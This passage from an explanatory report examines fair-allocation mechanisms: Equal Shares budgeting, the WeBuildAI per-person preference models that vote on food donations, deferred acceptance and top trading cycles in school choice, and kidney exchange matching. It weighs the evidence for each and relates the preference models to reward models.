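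Equal Shares divides the budget of 310,000 equally among the 414 voters, so each gets about 749. The 403 supporters of the larger project have 301,763 between them, which is 8,237 less than it costs. The other 11 voters have 8,237, which is enough for their own project. Once that project wins, the larger one no longer fits in the budget. The city would spend 2 per cent of the budget, and 97 per cent of the voters would get nothing.

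Raising the shares does not help. The larger project becomes affordable when each voter has about 769, but the procedure stops before then because the two projects together would cost 316,000, which is over the budget. Any rule that strictly satisfies extended justified representation has the same fault. The 11 voters are entitled to more than the price of their project, so the rule has to fund it, which rules out the project that everyone else wants. The greedy rule would fund the large project and leave 11 people with nothing, and most people would surely call that the better result.

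Such cases may be rare, because they require both a project that takes up almost the whole budget and a small group that wants something else. In Wieliczka, where each voter's share was 313 zł, a project costing half the budget would have needed about 1,600 supporters, or 24 per cent of the voters, provided they had not already spent their shares on other projects. Even so, a city may well have one large project that matters more than all the others.

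The 2024 paper instead changes the rule to let a project's supporters exceed their shares by a limited amount, so a project with very broad support can win even when those shares fall slightly short of its cost. *Komitee Equal Shares* reports that this leaves fewer voters without any funded project. But the change gives up part of the strict guarantee, and the three towns in 2023 used the original rule.

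Cities may also want protection against funding expensive projects with little support. The project that Świecie removed was expensive, and only one voter in seven supported it. Equal Shares with raised shares might have funded it, since the increases double or triple what each supporter can spend.

### The price in total satisfaction

If a project's value to each supporter is its cost, the greedy rule comes close to maximising total satisfaction, so any fairer rule usually has to give up some of that total. In the first example, A is worth 60 to each of six people and B is worth 40 to each of five, so the greedy rule's total is 560. Equal Shares replaces B with C, which only four people support, and the total falls by 7 per cent to 520.

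In the Polish reruns, the largest loss on this measure was 13 per cent, in Warsaw's citywide vote. *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction*, an analysis of Warsaw's ballots on the method's website, likewise finds that Equal Shares spends slightly less on the projects an average voter chose, though it funds more of them. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether voters care about the number of projects or the amount of money. Faliszewski and colleagues also found that more voters did better under Equal Shares than did worse. The average gap was 59 percentage points when they counted projects and 17 points when they counted money, the measure that favours the greedy rule.

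A project's cost is a poor measure of its effect, however. A critic could say that Equal Shares spreads a budget across many small projects, such as flower beds, when a city needs a few large ones. In Wieliczka the method passed over several of the most expensive projects, and in Aarau it mostly selected cheap ones. Supporters see this as an advantage because it gives small local initiatives a chance. Neither side has measured how the finished projects affected residents, and no one can determine that by comparing ballots.

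### Explaining why a project lost

Under the greedy rule, the proposer of a losing project can see at once that it lost because other projects had more votes and used up the money. Under Equal Shares, the reason can be hard to accept. In Wieliczka, a nature trail in the village of Pawlikowice that cost 100,000 zł lost because 43 per cent of its supporters had also voted for a popular scheme to replant green areas and had already paid 40,000 zł towards it. They had spent another 22,700 zł on other winners, which left the trail's supporters with only 93,900 zł. A project for "green lessons" in Mietniów lost because it cost 50,000 zł and its supporters had 49,998 zł left.

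Advice that a project needs more votes is also less useful under Equal Shares, because it matters who casts them. Boehmer and colleagues describe a project that would win with two more votes from people who still have money, but would still lose if those votes came from people who had spent theirs on other projects. It might also win if some of its supporters had not voted for a rival, which gives campaigners a reason to discourage votes for other projects.

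One proposal is for cities to publish an information package for each losing project, showing how much cheaper it would have had to be or how many more votes it would have needed. The package would give three vote figures, one each for extra voters who are the most helpful, the least helpful or chosen at random. The least favourable case is difficult to calculate in theory, but the proposed algorithm is fast enough for real elections. The proposal includes a sample package built from Wieliczka's ballots.

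The towns have already done some of this. Wieliczka's results page gives each project's support as a percentage of what it needed, answers questions about individual losing projects and links to a technical report that lets others check the calculation. Aarau held workshops before the vote. Such measures can show a proposer why a project lost, but checking the count requires a computer and all the ballots, whereas anyone can check a greedy count from a list of costs and vote totals. People may accept this in return for a fairer result, as participants in a laboratory study by Yang and colleagues did when they compared the two outcomes and judged Equal Shares fairer.

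## WeBuildAI: models of people that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food to organisations that serve people in need, and it has to choose a recipient for every donation. In a city budget vote, residents judge each project once, but asking people to vote on every decision would be impractical for an organisation that makes a hundred small ones a day. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) trained a separate model of each participant's judgements and had the models vote on every donation.

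Participants trained their models by choosing between two options at a time, much as annotators train a reward model, so WeBuildAI is the civic case closest to RLHF. It also resembles Conitzer and colleagues' proposal for simulated voters. The system seems never to have gone beyond testing, though writers often cite it as a deployment.

### Who should get the next donation

Grocery shops and other donors call the charity when they have food close to its expiry date. A dispatcher chooses a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posts the delivery on an app for volunteer drivers. At the time of the study, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient or came to mind, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

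Lee and colleagues define efficiency as short drives and equity as giving food to recipients with greater need. These goals conflict because donors are often in wealthier areas, where the nearest recipients also tend to be. Sending food to poorer areas may mean longer drives, which makes volunteers harder to find. The charity's staff were unsure how to balance efficiency and equity, so they were willing to let other people help decide.

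Staff emailed the charity's contacts, and the researchers accepted people roughly in the order they replied, while checking that the group was varied. The 23 participants were all three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six people from donor organisations. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who filled in a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

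The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead.

### Fitting a model to each person

In 2017 Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had studied what people connected with the charity considered a fair allocation. From the factors people mentioned most, the researchers kept eight for which they had reliable data:

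- the travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood
- its median income
- its access to fresh food
- the time since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it had received in the past three months
- the type of food

They left out the recipients' addresses and types, because these might hint at the clients' race, age or gender and prompt biased answers.

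In a one-hour session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions. Each question described two imaginary recipients by these factors and asked which should get the donation. The model assumes that participant i values recipient x at about

μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x,

where x lists the recipient's factors and βᵢ lists the weight that i gives to each factor. A person's judgement also varies from one question to the next, so the model adds random variation that follows a normal distribution. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the system's designers, sets the variance at one half. The chance that i prefers x to y is then

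P(x ≻ y) = Φ(μᵢ(x) − μᵢ(y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped. Training finds the weights that make the participant's answers most likely. This is almost the formula for a standard reward model, except that each person has their own scores.

Suppose a donation could go to a pantry 10 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 10 per cent poverty, or to a shelter 30 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 50 per cent poverty. Travel time and poverty rate both run from 0 to 60. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they are both 1/6 for the pantry, and 1/2 and 5/6 for the shelter. A participant with weights of −1 for travel time and 2 for poverty values the shelter one unit more than the pantry and would choose it 84 per cent of the time. Another participant, with weights of −3 and 1, would choose the pantry 63 per cent of the time.

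Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear weights predicted answers best and were the easiest to explain.

### Learned models and hand-made rules

In another session, participants could write their own rule by giving points to each factor. Fifteen people did this and then chose between their rule and the learned model. They first answered 50 new questions. The researchers then showed them both models as graphs labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", along with every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

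Complete results exist for 14 of them. On the 50 new questions, the learned models matched their owners' answers 83 per cent of the time on average, compared with 78 per cent for the hand-made rules. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The learned model was more accurate for ten people, and the two tied for one. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94 per cent for a food pantry employee to 56 per cent for a volunteer whose hand-made rule reached 80. Lee and colleagues noticed that the learned models did badly for people who said they had applied their rules inconsistently. They also caution that many participants had trained the learned model most recently, so it had the advantage of reflecting their latest views.

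The views people expressed also depended on how the researchers asked for them. One of the charity's employees thought about daily operations and gave weight to travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, but favoured poverty and income when she wrote a rule. She chose the model learned from her comparisons, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A shelter director chose his rule, although it predicted his choices with only 76 per cent accuracy and his learned model reached 90 per cent. He thought that policy should follow from principles, not from judgements about single cases. A model can therefore predict someone's choices accurately without representing what they think should happen, which matters for any system trained on comparisons.

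Eight participants dropped out before this session, mostly because their schedules or jobs changed. Their learned models still voted in the final algorithm, although the participants never had the chance to check them against a rule of their own. Four of the eight were donors, so most donors never reviewed their models.

### How the models vote

Every model ranks all the eligible recipients for each donation, and the Borda rule, which awards more points for higher places, combines the rankings. The votes are weighted by group because all but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. To set the weights, the researchers asked how to divide the votes and averaged the answers.

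| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people who answered gave the staff the largest share of the votes, saying that staff run the operation and know it best. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last, because donors have nothing to do with the food once it leaves their door. Recipients and volunteers fell in between, since recipients decide whether to accept a donation and volunteers deal with both donors and recipients. The participants set these weights themselves, but the weights gave nearly half the votes to the three staff members who already controlled the decisions. One employee's model counted about as much as the models of five recipients.

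The researchers chose the Borda rule partly because the models make mistakes. According to Procaccia, if two options have clearly different Borda scores under people's true rankings, errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse their order. Rules based on pairwise majorities lack this robustness, according to *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (2021), a thesis by Kahng, another of the designers. Lee and colleagues checked the models against the answers of the people they represented, but did not compare the combined ranking with a vote by those people.

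The dispatcher sees the top 12 recipients and makes the final choice. For each one, the screen shows its Borda score relative to the highest possible score, its average rank in each group, and any factor on which it is among the top 10 per cent of recipients. The list often left out every group's first choice, because the Borda rule favours recipients that everyone ranks fairly high. Seven participants asked to see the first choices as well.

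### One model for 1.3 million people

Two of the researchers, Noothigattu and Procaccia, had already tried a similar idea with the Moral Machine data on driverless cars. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 per person. They also fitted a model to each voter, but then merged the models into one. When a dilemma arises, the system uses the merged model to predict how society would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the prediction.

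Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the models have been merged. Under the merged model, the option with the highest average value wins or ties under every rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in people's rankings. These rules include the Borda rule and first-choice voting. In the example with 23 voters at the start of this report, by contrast, three rules produced three different winners from the same ballots.

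The theorem holds because the merged model gives each option a single average value and treats differences between voters as noise around it. The model could therefore never produce the majority cycle in that example. This makes decisions quick and consistent, but like a standard reward model, it assumes away much of the disagreement that voting rules exist to settle. Lee and colleagues kept the 23 models separate, so disagreements between people still affected the vote.

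Moral Machine visitors judged imaginary accidents with nothing at stake. The Pittsburgh participants also judged imaginary cases, but they worked for the donation service or used it, and many answered over 100 questions each. Their answers are probably better evidence of how people decide about something that affects them, although 23 people are too few to represent the city.

### A rerun of 1,760 donations

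Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on five months of the charity's records from 2018, which covered 1,760 donations and 380 eligible recipients.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations, from 0 (equal) to 100 | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of recipients with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
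| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations much more evenly, slightly favoured poorer areas and shortened the median drive. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

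The algorithm would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or could not take the type of food, but recipients in the rerun could not refuse a donation or miss a call, as they could with the dispatchers. The researchers also did not need to find a volunteer for each drive. In real use, a dispatcher would choose from a list of 12, so old habits could influence the results.

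Even a perfect simulation would not show how much the voting contributed, because Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and with random choice. Two of the eight factors concern recent donations, and a simple formula that used those two and distance might have spread the food just as well. To measure the value of combining 23 people's judgements, the researchers would also have had to test such a formula, or the three employees' models alone.

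### What participants said about fairness and trust

All the participants who finished the study said the process made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight felt more positive towards the charity, four of them because they had learned how hard the decisions were. Nearly all participants liked leaving the final decision to a human dispatcher, who might know things the models don't, such as, in one employee's example, that a recipient loves peaches and makes peach pies.

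The staff also learned about the people they worked with by looking at the models. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. After seeing that the volunteers' models varied, she suspected that she had been hearing mainly from those who complained.

One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff did not share her priorities, which were poverty, income and access to food. She still called the algorithm fair because many people had built it.

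The interviews are weak evidence about trust in general. The interviewers had built the system and had spent up to a year with the participants. One donor said he trusted the algorithm because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that would not apply to the thousands of people who never met them. No comparison group used an ordinary algorithm, and the participants gave their opinions before the system had allocated any food.

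### Whether the algorithm ever ran

The system in the 2019 paper was not yet in use, although the abstract describes a matching algorithm that "operates" a food donation service. The researchers connected their interface to the charity's existing software, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, and Lee and colleagues name field deployment as their next step.

No later account describes that step. In 2020, Carnegie Mellon University's *Using Technology to Help People Facing Food Insecurity* still described helping the charity gather data so that it could "eventually deploy AI". Kahng's thesis mentions experiments in the real world, and Procaccia's 2026 lecture reports only the results on historical data, so there is no period of live use to report. Under this report's grades of evidence, the comparisons and interviews are a laboratory study, and the allocation results are a rerun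 of recorded decisions.

Food Rescue Hero, the charity's software arm, now also supplies its platform to food rescue organisations in other cities. Its *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* explains that dispatchers routed every donation on the platform in 2023, a total of 43.5 million pounds of food. They had to search through the profiles of recipient organisations until October of that year, when a searchable map replaced some of this work. Dispatchers would have had little need to search if the 2019 system had been giving them ranked lists.

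The platform has since added Suggested Nonprofits, a tool that gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients. It removes those that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. Min Kyung Lee, who led the 2019 study, worked with Food Rescue Hero on the research behind it. The account mentions no models of individual people and no vote, so the tool seems to keep only the list of relevant factors from the earlier work.

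In 2019, the charity's staff also gave the most weight to distance and time since the last donation. The other groups gave similar weight to poverty, income and food access, which the new tool leaves out. Food Rescue Hero says it would like to include food insecurity but lacks consistent data for all the areas it serves. The choice of factors has therefore depended on what data is available, though it was supposed to be based on the 23 models.

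Logan Laizure, who coordinates dispatch at 412 Food Rescue, says the tool helps experienced staff spread donations to newer or underserved recipients and makes it quicker to train new employees. Hannah Ridge, a director at Food Rescue Hero, writes that deliveries to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch. That is encouraging, but sites with unusually few deliveries in one period will often get more in the next anyway, and she gives no comparison with organisations that did not use the tool.

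Ridge makes this claim in an article with a section headed "Local Knowledge Beats Any Algorithm". She argues that dispatchers know things no database holds, such as that a shelter is full because of the rain, or that a manager leaves at 2:30 on Tuesdays to collect her daughter. Lee and colleagues never proposed the full automation she argues against, but her examples suggest a limit to their method. Even a model that copies its owner faithfully can base its votes only on the eight factors it was trained on.

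### Two projects out of fourteen

Partnerships of this kind often fail to reach deployment. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, international organisations and government services about 14 AI projects. Many had expected a working product, but only two projects had reached deployment. Interviewees often found that the priorities of funders and technical teams had displaced their own, although many still thought the projects were worthwhile. The sample is small and some projects were still under way, so two in 14 is not a reliable estimate of the success rate.

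412 Food Rescue did better than most of these organisations, since the partnership eventually contributed to a tool that its dispatchers use. The redesign of the matching system at Feeding America, a national network of food banks, was a clearer success. According to Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026), researchers redesigned the system to balance efficiency and equity, and the new version directed more donations to smaller food banks and reduced waste.

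The Pittsburgh charity has also adopted other tools from researchers. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model system that the charity has used since May 2025 to sort volunteers' feedback so that staff can follow up on problems. The system doesn't decide who gets food. *AI-based Volunteer Engagement for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms* describes algorithms for choosing which volunteers to notify and when. Researchers applied some of those findings with Food Rescue Hero and ran a randomised trial, a stronger test than the voting models ever had.

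## School choice and kidney exchange

The voting models in Pittsburgh seem never to have gone beyond testing. Economists who design matching systems have had more success getting public bodies to adopt their rules. New York began using a matching rule in 2003 to assign pupils to high schools, and Boston chose the same rule in 2005. Kidney exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to match donors' kidneys to patients. Unlike a budget vote, which produces one list of projects for a whole town, a matching system gives each person a separate result, such as a school place.

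### How the old Boston rule punished honest lists

Boston families ranked up to five schools when a child started kindergarten or a new stage of schooling. Each school gave priority first to children with a guaranteed place, then to those with a sibling at the school, then, for half of its places, to those who lived within walking distance. Lottery numbers broke ties.

*The Boston Public School Match* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues) describes how the city assigned school places at the time. In the first round, each school considered only the children who had listed it first and gave them places in order of priority. These decisions were final. In the second round, schools with places left considered the children who had listed them second, and so on down the lists.

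Suppose three pupils are applying to three schools with one place each.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hill | Park | Lake |
| Ben | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Cara | Park | Hill | Lake |

Park's order of priority is Ana, Cara, Ben. Hill's is Ben, Ana, Cara. Lake takes whoever is left.

In the first round, Ana gets Hill because nobody else listed it first. Ben and Cara both listed Park first, and Cara gets it because she has the higher priority. Ben's second choice is Hill, where he has the highest priority, but Ana already has the place. He ends up at Lake, his last choice. If he had listed Hill first, he would have got a place there.

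### Evidence of tactical ranking

Boston's own school guide told parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" to improve their chance of getting their first choice. A parents' group in the west of the city advised members to put a popular school first only if they put a less popular, "safe" one second. After a 2003 newspaper article about the problem, the school district gave its records to a group of economists and asked them to show that families were ranking schools strategically.

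Nobody knew the families' true preferences, so Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for a choice that is a mistake whatever a family wants. Listing a school second is such a mistake if more children list it first than it has places, because it fills up in the first round. Some families clearly knew this. The Lyndon school had 50 places, and 151 children listed it first but only 45 second. The drop from first to second choices was larger at schools that had been oversubscribed the year before, which suggests parents were reacting to the competition. The drop was much smaller or absent at popular schools open to the whole city, where no neighbourhood group was advising parents. The Timilty middle school, for example, had 263 places, and 618 children listed it first and 536 second.

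Of the 15,135 pupils in the study, 2,910, or 19 per cent, listed two oversubscribed schools at the top. The rule left 782 of them without a place at any school on their lists, and 63 of these, only 0.4 per cent of all pupils, would have got a place if they had left out the second school. This figure is a minimum because it counts only one kind of mistake. It is also uncertain, because the economists' reconstruction of the old rule disagreed with the city's actual assignments for 5.9 to 8.3 per cent of pupils, depending on the grade. The records show that some families understood the system better than others, but not how much harm this did overall.

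### Deferred acceptance on the same example

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the deferred acceptance algorithm in 1962. Schools hold applicants provisionally and can replace them until the end. With the same three pupils, it works as follows:

1. Ana applies to Hill, and Ben and Cara apply to Park. Hill holds Ana. Park holds Cara and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Hill, which prefers him to Ana. Hill holds Ben and rejects Ana.
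3. Ana applies to Park, where she has the highest priority. Park holds Ana and rejects Cara.
4. Cara applies to Hill, which keeps Ben and rejects her.
5. Cara applies to Lake, which takes her. Nobody is left to apply, so the places become final.

Ben now gets Hill, although he listed Park first. A school compares applicants only by priority, regardless of where they put the school on their lists or how late they apply, so Ben risks nothing by trying Park first. Theorists have proved that the rule is strategyproof for pupils as long as lists can be of any length, meaning that no pupil can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. No rule of this kind can be strategyproof for schools as well.

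The clearing house that assigns new American doctors to hospitals was using an algorithm with results equivalent to those of Gale and Shapley's about a decade before their paper. Several regions of the United Kingdom instead matched medical graduates to posts by rules like Boston's from the 1960s on, and abandoned each rule after participants gamed it.

The Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance in July 2005. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise or who strategise badly. Officials also expected to learn from honest lists which schools families wanted.

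Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues simulated the change in Boston by rerunning the 2001–02 lists. Under deferred acceptance, 73.7 per cent of elementary pupils got their stated first choice, compared with 77.9 per cent under the old rule. Because families had written those lists for the old rule, the rerun shows only that the change would do little harm if they kept submitting the same lists. The old rule also does well on this measure by design. In the example, it gives two pupils their first choice, while deferred acceptance gives no pupil theirs. *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues, 2017) reports that Boston was still using deferred acceptance more than a decade after the change.

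### New York before and after

New York's old system had different faults. Pupils applied to up to five high school programmes, each programme made its own offers, and the process stopped after three rounds of letters. Some pupils held several offers while others had none. Programmes could see where a pupil had ranked them, and some considered only pupils who had ranked them first. Schools were tactical too, and a deputy chancellor described some that would declare 40 places and fill another 60 outside the process.

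In 2003 New York City adopted deferred acceptance, let pupils list up to 12 programmes, and hid the rankings from schools. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, in *The New York City High School Match*, reported that in the first year about 3,000 pupils had to go to a school they had not chosen, down from about 30,000 the year before. They called their report very preliminary. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, later followed a narrower group of pupils from application to enrolment and found a smaller but still large improvement.

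| Measure | Old system, 2002–03 | Deferred acceptance, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the comparison | 70,358 | 66,921 |
| Placed in the main round | 48% | 82% |
| Placed by officials at the end | 37% | 11% |
| Left the city's public schools | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Enrolled at a different school from the one assigned | 18.6% | 11.4% |
| Average distance to the assigned school | 3.36 miles | 4.05 miles |

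Pupils travelled farther partly because officials had tended to send unplaced pupils to schools near their homes. Judging by the pupils' rankings, the better match made up for the longer journey. Test scores and graduation rates also rose among the kinds of pupils officials had been most likely to place.

This evidence is much stronger than Boston's, but it compares only two consecutive years, and the city was also opening small high schools at the time. The researchers found that the pupils and the average quality of schools changed little between the two years. Two of the three researchers had advised the city on the new system.

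The main reason for the gains was probably the computer's ability to process applications until everyone had an answer, not honest ranking. In simulations with the new lists, deferred acceptance left about half of the pupils unplaced when it had to stop after three rounds of applications, and about a quarter when it had unlimited rounds but only five choices per pupil.

The 2017 study also measured pupils' welfare on a scale where zero means every pupil goes to the nearest school with room and 100 is the best possible total. The new system scored 80. Further changes to the algorithm, including dropping the schools' priorities, would have added only about three points. By 2012 nearly 80,000 pupils a year were choosing among 691 programmes under a form of deferred acceptance, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Preferences and Outcomes*.

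### New Orleans and top trading cycles

Under deferred acceptance, Ana ends up at Park and Ben at Hill, although each would prefer the other's school. The top trading cycles algorithm lets them swap. Each pupil points to their favourite school, and each school points to the pupil with the highest priority there. Ana points to Hill, Hill to Ben, Ben to Park, and Park back to Ana. This forms a cycle, so each pupil in it gets the school they point to. The algorithm then removes them and repeats with whoever is left, which sends Cara to Lake.

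Top trading cycles is also strategyproof for pupils, and no other assignment could make one pupil better off without making another worse off. But Cara wanted Park and has higher priority there than Ben, who got the place. Economists call this justified envy. Deferred acceptance prevents it, but no algorithm can always prevent justified envy and also guarantee that no pupil could be made better off without making another worse off.

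A Boston task force had at first recommended top trading cycles. Payzant rejected it because he thought some priorities, such as having a sibling at a school, belonged to that school and should not be traded. New Orleans chose top trading cycles in 2012 for OneApp, a single application process for most of the city's schools. Officials wanted as many pupils as possible to get their first choice. Alvin Roth, one of the designers, writes in *Top trading cycles (and recollections of New Orleans), in AER:Insights* (2020) that he knew of no earlier use of the algorithm in a widely used system.

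The city replaced it with deferred acceptance after one year. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues give three reasons:

- The city wanted to attract schools that select pupils by audition, which might try to recruit pupils outside the system if the algorithm ignored their priorities.
- A state voucher programme had brought in private schools, and state officials thought that a family passed over despite higher priority might be able to sue.
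- Staff could not explain to parents why another child had got a place. Under deferred acceptance, they could say that the other child had higher priority.

The change only slightly reduced the number of pupils who got their first choice. In a rerun of the first year's lists, an average of 772 out of 1,196 applicants got their first choice under top trading cycles and 762 under deferred acceptance. The number with justified envy fell from 158 to zero. The designers later proved that when each school has one place, top trading cycles keeps justified envy as low as any strategyproof and efficient rule can (Abdulkadiroǧlu, Che and colleagues, 2020, *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching*). They suggest that this result might have helped officials defend top trading cycles. It might have eased the difficulty with parents, but it would not have removed the legal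 risk or the problem with auditions.

San Francisco's school board approved a version of top trading cycles in March 2010, but the district's staff seem never to have implemented it. The district later declined to disclose the algorithm it did use.

### Lists that do not match what families want

Families can safely rank schools honestly under a strategyproof rule, but they still have to understand and believe this. Leaving a favourite school off the list does no harm if the child has no chance there, but parents may misjudge that chance or keep using tactics they learned under the old rule. The Boston designers expected that word of mouth might take several years to reflect the new rule. They cited a laboratory experiment in which deferred acceptance produced better matches as participants gained experience.

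In the first year of New York's school match, about 5,100 pupils appealed against their assignments, including around 300 who had received the school they listed first. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that some had poor information about new programmes, and that it is hard to get 13- and 14-year-olds to state their preferences. Some of the 300 may have changed their minds, so the figure is weak evidence of how many families rank schools wrongly. In the second year, the share of pupils placed in the main round rose from 82 to 87.3 per cent, which may partly reflect learning.

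New York also added two rules that gave some pupils a reason to misreport their preferences. The first limited each list to 12 programmes, and more than 22,000 pupils used all 12 places in the first year. A pupil whose 12 favourite programmes are all very competitive may do better to replace one with a safer school. The second gave pupils who scored in the top 2 per cent on a reading test automatic admission to certain programmes, but only if they ranked them first, so these pupils had the same reason to rank tactically as Boston's parents.

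### How a kidney exchange chooses its matches

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but is incompatible. A kidney exchange matches these patient-donor pairs with one another. Each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient on condition that their own patient receives one.

A type O kidney suits every blood type, but a type O patient needs a type O kidney. A type A patient can take a kidney from a type A or type O donor, and a type AB patient can take one from a donor of any blood type.

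| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

Pair 1's blood types are compatible, so something else, such as antibodies, must prevent a direct transplant. In a cycle of three, donor 1 could give to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1. Alternatively, pairs 1 and 4 could swap. Donor 1 has only one kidney to give, so the exchange must choose between the two plans.

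Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, explain how software makes the choice. It lists every possible cycle c and gives it a weight w(c), the sum of the weights of its transplants. A variable x(c) is 1 if the cycle goes ahead and 0 if it does not. The software then maximises

Σ w(c) · x(c), subject to Σ x(c) ≤ 1 for each pair, summed over the cycles that include that pair.

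If every transplant has a weight of one, the cycle of three scores 3 and the swap scores 2, so the software picks the cycle. Finding the best combination is NP-hard when cycles can include more than two pairs, and exchanges use integer programming to find it.

Most exchanges limit cycles to between two and four pairs because all the operations in a cycle have to happen at once. Otherwise, a donor could withdraw after their own patient had received a kidney. Economists proposed top trading cycles for kidney exchange in 2004, but exchanges never used it, partly because it can require long cycles.

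Chains avoid some of this difficulty. A chain begins with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a patient without asking for one in return. That patient's donor then gives to a second patient, and so on. Every pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so if a donor withdraws, the chain ends, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The software treats an altruistic donor as a pair whose patient needs no kidney.

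### Failed matches and hospitals that keep easy pairs

Some of the transplants that the software plans never happen. Final tests may show that a patient would reject the kidney, or a donor may fall ill, and if one transplant in a simultaneous cycle falls through, the others do too. Suppose that each transplant has an independent 80 per cent chance of going ahead. The cycle of three then succeeds 51 per cent of the time and produces 1.54 transplants on average, compared with 1.28 for the swap. If the chance is 60 per cent, the cycle produces 0.65 on average and the swap 0.72. Whenever the chance is below two-thirds, the swap produces more transplants on average, but a program that maximizes the number of planned transplants will still choose the cycle.

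Hospitals may also have a reason not to register all their pairs. Suppose that pairs 1 and 4 are patients of the same hospital. If it registers both, the exchange picks the cycle of three, and only one of the hospital's two patients gets a kidney. If the hospital arranges a swap between them itself, both do, but patients 2 and 3 get nothing, and the total falls from three transplants to two. Under deferred acceptance, pupils don't lose by being honest, but an exchange that simply maximises transplants can leave a hospital's patients worse off if it registers all its pairs. Theorists have proposed other objectives for the software that would give participants better incentives.

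### Public judgements as a tie-breaker

Exchanges often have several plans with the same number of transplants, so the weights can decide who gets a kidney. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees usually set these weights in an ad hoc and often opaque way. Factors in the American policy they describe include whether a patient has previously donated an organ and which hospital registered the pair. They tried to derive weights from the public's moral judgements.

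They first asked 100 people, recruited through the online job platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, which characteristics a kidney allocation policy should and should not consider. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised the number. Health-related behaviour came next, followed by general health. Most participants thought the policy should not consider race.

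Another 289 participants then compared imaginary patients who differed in three ways. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight kinds of patient. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons. They chose the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank in 56.1 per cent, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 43.5 per cent.

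Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into a weight for each kind of patient and used the weights only to break ties, so preferring young patients could not reduce the number of transplants. In simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked patients in the same order. Using weights at all made a large difference to patients in pairs with blood types in low demand, such as a type O patient with a type A donor.

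No exchange used these weights. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and write that real use would require doctors, policymakers and exchange participants to take part. Study participants also imagined giving a single kidney to one of two people on a waiting list, but patients in an exchange bring their own donors, and people may think this changes what is fair.

A single weight for each kind of patient also hides disagreement among participants, much as a standard reward model does. The follow-up paper *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used data from the same research group and a model economists developed to study demand for cars. It too relied on a simulated exchange.

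### Private places and a shared model

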